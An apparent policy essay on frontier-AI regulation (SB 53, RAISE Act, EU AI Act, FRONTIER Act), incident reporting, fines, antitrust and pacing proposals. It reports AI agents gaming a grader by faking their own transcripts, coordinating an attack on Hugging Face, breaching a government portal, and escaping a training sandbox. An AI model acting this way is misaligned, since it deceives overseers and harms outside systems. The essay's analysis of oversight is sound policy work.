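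The European Union's AI Act covers many uses of AI and has a chapter on general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with that chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act also binds companies that do not sign.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
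| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to manage the risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
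| Outside evaluators | The company must describe how it uses them | The same | The code requires them for most models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious risks | Nothing in the Act; general state labour law applies | The EU's whistleblower directive applies |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
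| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53's most important requirement is that large developers comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't. This makes a company's own promises legally binding, including many that nobody could enforce before.

But companies still write their own frameworks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the law sets no specific standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can also loosen its framework and wait up to 30 days before publishing the new version with its reasons. Anthropic narrowed a security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which would have been legal under SB 53 as long as the company published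 the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The law may discourage ambitious promises, because the state can fine a company that skips a test it promised but not one that promised no tests. A minimum standard would remove the advantage of promising little, which is one reason the EU's code is stronger on paper. The code calls for independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

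The American laws are stronger than the EU's on internal deployment. Both require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company and to send summaries to the state, normally every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the regulator to agree to it. The EU's rules apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model used only inside the company.

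### Which incidents a company has to report

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" but defines them so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents faked entries in their own transcripts. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is not a safety control, and that their small, obvious experiments put nobody at risk. A prosecutor could reply that 1,200 agents secretly working together is the kind of warning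 the law is meant to catch. But the company is the first to decide whether an incident counts, and if it decides that one doesn't, the state may never hear of it.

New York uses the same definition, but its 72-hour deadline starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company cannot gain time by leaving its own inquiry unfinished. Both deadlines still favour a company that monitors poorly.

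Neither law requires a developer whose agents break into a system to tell the system's owner. If either law had applied to OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, it would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

A broader definition would cover more near misses but might overwhelm the people reading the reports. If every escape from a sandbox counted, a company running tens of thousands of agents could file hundreds of reports a month, most of them trivial. Companies could list minor cases in a monthly log and report immediately only when agents reached someone else's system or deceived their overseers.

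### Protection for whistleblowers

Where the state has no inspectors, employees are its best source of information. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents when they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. If the company dismisses one of these employees and the employee shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell each complainant every month what the company has done about the complaint.

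An engineer on a product team who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and many dangerous practices in AI are legal. SB 53 probably does not protect METR's staff at Anthropic either, because they are not Anthropic's employees.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law partly fills the gap. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report a substantial danger to public safety even when the practice they report is legal. Someone at a frontier company could therefore be better protected in New York than in California, but only if they knew to look outside the AI statute.

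### SB 53's first year

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of the law. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The aim is to learn more about the risks before writing stricter rules. The study calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that could fully automate its own development.

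Those are large gaps in verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The public cannot yet judge how well incident reporting works. Companies send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and CalMatters (2025) noted that nobody can obtain them through a public records request. The office may share them with legislators and the governor. From January 2027 it must publish an annual report with anonymised totals, which will provide the first official count of incidents. A low count could mean that few incidents occurred, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they failed to notice incidents.

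The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours disclosure over technical mandates or official approval before release, because disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one for leaving companies' disclosures unchecked, since lawmakers can't respond to risks that companies have described inaccurately.

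### The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate. The most complete one on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with two more members from each party (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

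The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three tiers of duties. Any developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports on its models and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo an independent audit every year. The very largest, perhaps five companies, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that July's attack did not qualify.

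The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, lists a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could enforce the act. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verification organisations remained independent of the industry.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and a developer that ignored one could face a penalty of $10 million a day. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this power but objected that companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. The government would have to notice the danger and act after the release.

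The bill also lacks whistleblower protection, which an earlier draft included, and gives officials no power to demand documents beyond what companies must report. According to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems. He also hoped that a committee would take up the bill in September.

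LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee early that month. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. By early December, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act or a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

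Shutdown powers and incident reports work much better together than in separate laws. An official needs the reports to know when to stop a model, and without the power to stop it can only pass alarming reports on to someone else.

### When a fine is worth paying

A company that thinks only about money will compare its gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If the chance is 10% and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000.

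Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it took in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine in just under eight minutes. The table compares the fines for one violation lasting 90 days. The EU's 3% is calculated on $68 billion, a full year's revenue at the same pace.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% detection | Expected fine at 50% detection | Time for Anthropic to earn the maximum |
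|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million | 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act | $90 million | $9 million | $45 million | 12 hours |
| EU AI Act | About $2 billion | $204 million | $1 billion | 11 days |

If a company could gain $20 million by skipping a month of safety tests that its framework requires, the fine under SB 53 would be too small to deter it, even if detection were certain. Under the FRONTIER Act, skipping the tests would lose the company money on average once the chance of detection passed 22%. Audits and whistleblowers could plausibly raise the chance of detection to that level.

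Daily fines also give a company a reason to correct a violation quickly, because hiding it for another month adds $30 million to the fine. They are less effective against a violation that lasts only a day. The EU figure overstates the fine for now, since the Act uses the previous year's revenue and Anthropic's was far smaller in 2025. But a percentage fine rises with a company's revenue, while California's $1 million becomes less significant as the company grows.

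Suspending a model could cost a company far more than a fine. If a 45-day order stopped a model that brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $4.2 billion. Even a 1% chance of such an order has an expected cost of $42 million, or 42 times SB 53's maximum fine. But the FRONTIER Act allows suspension only for imminent catastrophes, so a company that filed a misleading report would have little reason to fear suspension. Governments may also hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks use every day.

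These sums include only the fine, but being caught could cost a company more. Prosecutors may be able to count several violations in one episode. A court finding could also lower the share price, and a 1% fall from Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading would have cost shareholders $17.5 billion. But Facebook's shares rose in July 2019 when news broke that it would pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case.

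### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is an early test of whether a state can hold a developer responsible for actions no one told its agents to take.

Much will depend on what counts as "foreseeable". OpenAI can argue that nobody had previously seen hundreds of agents organise an attack to find out how a test was scored, but the state can point to the New York Times report that executives ignored staff's security concerns months earlier. The state does not have to show that anyone predicted this particular attack if it can show that managers knew the agents were poorly contained.

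A win for the state would show every developer that poor containment can be expensive, without requiring a new statute. But it would come late, because the state filed its case four months after the attack, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and large cases often take years. The parties might settle sooner, but that could leave the evidence private and the legal question open.

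A settlement could still be the more durable result if it included continuing duties. A judge could order OpenAI to keep better logs and admit an outside monitor for ten years, and can enforce such an order even if the company changes its mind. The two attorneys general who negotiated OpenAI's restructuring obtained broadly similar conditions without a trial.

### Liability and insurance

Victims can sue too, but generally not under the new state laws. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue. Victims would usually have to prove negligence, meaning the developer took less care than it should have. Nobody has settled how much care is enough, although courts may eventually use safety frameworks and the EU's code as a guide.

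Strict liability would remove that problem by making developers pay for certain harms however careful they were. Supporters argue that developers should bear the cost because they control the risk and profit from it. Opponents reply that developers cannot foresee everything customers will do with a model, and that strict liability might lead them to withhold useful systems or stop publishing model weights. A compromise would apply strict liability only to what a developer's agents do during its own tests and internal work, where no customer is involved.

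Liability works badly when the harm is either small or catastrophic. The attack on Hugging Face did modest damage, so compensation would be modest too, even though the behaviour was alarming. After a catastrophe, the compensation owed could exceed the company's assets, and some victims might not be alive to sue.

Compulsory insurance could help with large but survivable accidents. Insurers would want to see audits and might charge more when monitoring is weak. But in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had sought permission to exclude AI from some corporate policies because they could not estimate the losses.

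Nuclear power was also hard to insure in the 1950s. American law now requires the operator of each large reactor site to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all operators contribute to a shared fund of around $16 billion. This made the industry insurable and gave operators a financial interest in each other's safety. Critics call the cap on operators' liability a subsidy because others bear any loss above it.

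### Governments as customers

A government can write safety conditions into its contracts without waiting for a new law. It could refuse to buy from a developer that has no outside evaluator or that fails to report incidents. This would most affect companies that want government contracts, and least affect developers that sell only to consumers.

The same power can work against safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Other companies could conclude that keeping their own restrictions may lose them contracts. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a federal agency could in principle use a contract to override some of the state's rules.

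### Federal preemption of state laws

The federal FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. This would displace the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The Act's sponsors want to avoid what one of them, Scott Peters, called a "fifty-state patchwork".

The patchwork of state laws is still small. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, calls New York's 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days, but a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Compliance would take more work if more states adopted conflicting requirements and the same few engineers had to prepare a different report for each.

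Supporters of state laws see them as a backup when the federal government does nothing. The preemption in the FRONTIER Act would last indefinitely. The June draft had a three-year limit, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the bill has no time limit. The sponsors narrowed its scope, and Capitol Releases reported that the consumer group Public Knowledge then supported the bill. Another supporter still wanted to keep state laws until their federal replacements were ready, according to a separate statement on Capitol Releases.

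That seems a reasonable minimum, because the federal rules might never take effect. Companies could challenge them as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties but left its preemption standing, nobody would have to report anything. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that makes the preemption apply only while the federal duties are in force.

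SB 53 lets California designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. Companies that follow the designated rule then comply with the state's as well, so they would file only one report. If Congress or a president later weakened the federal rule, California would have to withdraw the designation, and the state duty would still apply.

### Expertise, secrecy and rules that age

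The California office that receives incident reports mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes. New York gave the job to its financial regulator, which has experience supervising large companies but not reading a model's reasoning. Opponents of regulation can fairly argue that officials who don't understand frontier AI may approve whatever a company shows them or order useless measures.

But governments rarely hire experts before they have work for them. The UK's AI Security Institute recruited researchers who now test frontier models, and New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new office so that it won't have to rely entirely on the state budget. Governments also have to keep the people they hire or consult. Since working on the Carnegie study, one author has gone to California's emergency office, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

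Another difficulty is that both states let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without disclosing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The originals could be important evidence in court. Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Investigators could compare a public report with the private version, as METR did when it judged that Anthropic's August report understated how much the company's research had sped up. METR did not accuse Anthropic of breaking the law. With a subpoena, a state could make the same comparison without the company's invitation and without publishing its secrets.

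Technical thresholds are likely to become outdated quickly. Developers keep getting more from the same computing power, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may soon be as dangerous as today's best. California's technology department must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. New York's office can consider new reporting requirements by itself, which is faster. Companies dislike that flexibility because the rules can change after they have planned a product. It also usually allows a regulator to loosen rules quickly.

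### Smaller developers

Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants small companies to spend their time on technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape". The cost of an annual audit would burden a start-up more than Google, just as the cost of supervision burdens small banks more than large ones.

But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical incidents, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company could raise billions from investors, train a very capable model, sell nothing, and face no fine under either law for hiding an incident. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might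 then be necessary.

The FRONTIER Act ties its heavier duties partly to spending on AI development, which is a better guide to what a company can build. Lawmakers could also keep incident reporting mandatory for every company but reduce the paperwork for small ones. A short incident report costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

### The new Congress and changes of government

Bills that the current Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but committee work starts over. Democrats won both houses in November and will choose the new committee chairs. To enact a bill, they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

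The change could help the FRONTIER Act, which already has sponsors in both parties. But it could also upset the bargain behind the bill, because preemption is much of what the bill offers to companies and to Republicans who dislike state regulation. Democrats may lose the votes they need or Trump's signature if they remove preemption, but they may lose members who prefer the state laws if they keep it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

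Even a law that survives an election can have little effect if nobody carries it out. The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, whom the commerce secretary could appoint without Senate confirmation. The act provides no money for the office, and a hostile administration could leave the post empty. Bodies that exist only by executive order are even easier to remove. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 to investigate major hacks, lost all its members in January 2025 while it was examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

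Dividing enforcement between federal and state officials makes this kind of neglect less damaging. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue under the federal law, so a president who lost interest could not stop every case. State enforcement also continues in the meantime. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins, so any preemption that Congress adopts would override laws already in force.

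## Holding competing developers to one standard

Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would not apply to a laboratory in China. Until a rule covers every developer, a company that takes more care than its rivals puts itself at a disadvantage. It releases later, spends computing power on tests instead of on its next model, and may lose customers and researchers to faster rivals. Managers can tolerate this for a while, but each rival release gives them another reason to drop the safety measure, and they can argue that dropping it barely changes the total danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened their safety policies for this kind of reason.

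Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field because they did not think they could safely slow down alone.

### A game between two developers

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The points in the table combine a company's profits with what it expects to lose from accidents.

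| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 9 |
| A races | A gets 9, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (9 instead of 6) or races (3 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down does not solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise.

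Now suppose they sign an agreement under which an inspector catches a cheat with probability *p*, and a company that is caught loses *F* points. Racing against a rival that keeps the agreement is now worth 9 − *pF* on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 6, so it is the better choice when *pF* is greater than 3. With a penalty of 10 points, the inspector has to catch more than 30% of cheats. With a penalty of 4 points, it has to catch more than 75%. With a penalty of 2 points, racing is still the better choice even if the inspector catches every cheat.

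If the rival cheats, slowing down is the better choice once *pF* is greater than 2. When *pF* is above 3, a company is better off slowing down whatever it expects its rival to do, so the two don't have to trust each other. But the penalty would have to be large. If each point were worth $1 billion, the EU's maximum fine for Anthropic, about $2 billion, would not be enough even if the inspector caught every cheat.

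Real companies compete repeatedly, which can discourage cheating. A company that cheats gains 3 points in the first year, but if its rival finds out and races from then on, the cheater loses 3 points in every later year. This threat works only if the later years matter. It wouldn't deter a company that expected a single year's lead to settle the contest for good, and some people in the industry think self-improving AI could produce such a lead.

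The example also leaves out other complications. There are more than two developers, and one that never signed can spoil the agreement for the rest. The inspector might accuse an honest company. A company in second place may have more to gain from racing than the leader. Executives disagree about how dangerous racing is, so they may put different numbers in the table. The worst losses would fall on people the table leaves out, so an outcome worth 3 to each company could be far worse for everyone else.

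### What American competition law allows

An inspector and a penalty make the agreement work, but they also help prove in court that it exists. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to limit output is a standard example of the kind condemned outright, and that a joint pause looks very much like one.

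Arguing that the pause is for safety might not help in court. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which said its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

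Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little to hold anyone to the pause. A formal joint agreement carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This would be easier to defend than a joint agreement, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

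Companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because similar public statements alone do not amount to one.

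One narrower option is a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, described by Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. It would exempt companies sharing information about threats, which would help with security but would not cover a slowdown. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than is implied by the companies' request. The Defense Production Act can already protect companies that coordinate under a government-supervised agreement, and the government used it in 2020 for medical supplies. The Justice Department and the FTC are also revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

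Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution but the least likely to come soon. If a law required every developer to stop at a given threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The letter of 28 July 2026 had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all employees of companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

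The letter specifies no measure, verifier or penalty, so nobody can break it. It also carries the least legal risk of the proposals, because US law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government.

One objection is that open letters do not slow anyone down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. The 2026 letter asks for much less and has the support of people who would have to carry out a slowdown. OpenAI also endorsed the aim, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", and a company can support a future slowdown without giving up anything now.

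### Amodei's plan and the 14-day wait

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps: embedded evaluators at every company, coordination between companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He argued for acting now because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He does not want to halt training, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

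The September essay did not specify how much AI companies should slow down. The November essay proposed a legal "speed limit", a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

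Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says 14 days is so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six legal waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is at least in the range Amodei says would help. Both totals are upper limits, because a company can keep using its previous model for research during the wait.

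A company could also shorten or avoid the wait by reading its terms narrowly. The 14 days apply to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and start after training, so the company might use an unfinished version before training ends, or describe a new model as no advance. Embedded evaluators could check for both. Anthropic's own wait is voluntary, but if the company wrote it into its safety framework, California could fine it for a breach. Anthropic can lawfully wait on its own, and could do so under a statute, but a private agreement with OpenAI to wait might be unlawful.

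Critics also object to who is proposing the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage", which reassures the leading company much more than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a related problem with Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry to better safety practices by example, which is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to do so, and this pushes its rivals to move faster.

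These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, but they do not show that the rules would be bad. The cost to Anthropic so far seems modest, as its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the wait.

### OpenAI's limits and what perplexity measures

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later Altman and Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

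The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens. Suppose that at four successive points in a piece of code, a model gives the correct next token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83, as if the model had been choosing each time between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 every time would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

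OpenAI measures this loss on its own unpublished code after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1 between those points.

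One clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than computing power is that perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods. Cotra called it a natural metric to set limits around, in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

It is easy to game, though. Suppose the agreed limit is a loss of 0.76 per token, and a company's model has a total loss of 70 on a test file of 100 tokens. Its loss per token is 0.70, which breaks the limit because it is below 0.76. If the company builds the model with a vocabulary of longer tokens, the same file might contain only 80. A model that predicts the whole file equally well would then have a loss of 70/80, or about 0.88 per token, which is within the limit. Measuring the loss per character would prevent this trick, because changing the vocabulary doesn't change the number of characters in the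 file. But a company could also choose test code that is harder to predict, or move part of its training to a later stage that the measure ignores.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In the example's terms, neither *p* nor *F* has a value yet. Companies that each adopt the limit on their own would face little legal risk but also little pressure to comply. A binding agreement between them would raise problems under the Sherman Act.

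### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

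The table shows how this could affect a hypothetical limit set at a loss of 0.89. The Japanese site oaoage collected the figures from Kaplan's post.

| Model | Loss | Capability index | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's own curve has the same problem. Mowshowitz points out that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, over almost three years in which most progress came from later training.

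Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He may well be right, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a grader worked. His other objection is that each company tests on its own code, so people can compare the slopes of different companies' curves but not the numbers themselves.

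An outside evaluator could solve that last problem by keeping one secret test and running every company's models on it. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so it has to be combined with other measurements, as Pachocki proposed. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to have embedded evaluators check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how a company divides its computing power.

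These measures track the danger more closely but are harder to determine precisely, as METR found when it studied the speed of research at Anthropic. A limit probably needs both a crude number that is hard to dispute and a better one that requires judgement. Kaplan's post, unlike OpenAI's, names a verifier, but his measures do not yet have an agreed limit or a penalty.

### A standards body like FINRA

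In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It would test frontier models before deployment. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September.

FINRA is a private organisation funded by fees from the brokers it regulates. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. It has leverage because brokers generally cannot deal with the public unless they are members. An AI body with the same powers would supply the inspector and the penalty in the example, but Congress would have to make membership compulsory.

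The model would also help with competition law, as long as a government agency supervised the body. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off a broker without a hearing, when the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. If the AI body were purely private, a small developer that failed a test could make a similar complaint about its larger competitors.

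The comparison with FINRA is weakest on the number of firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. Perhaps five companies develop frontier AI, and they would supply most of a similar body's money and expertise. FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, although it and its predecessor had inspected his brokerage for years. FINRA said afterwards that the part of the business where the fraud took place was outside its jurisdiction. A body that only tested models before deployment would similarly miss how companies used them internally.

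Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. Rubio-Licht also reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. That support may matter more than the talks about a standards body, because the Act would require some outside assessment.

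### Slowdowns and continued acceleration

Companies have slowed down without an agreement. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

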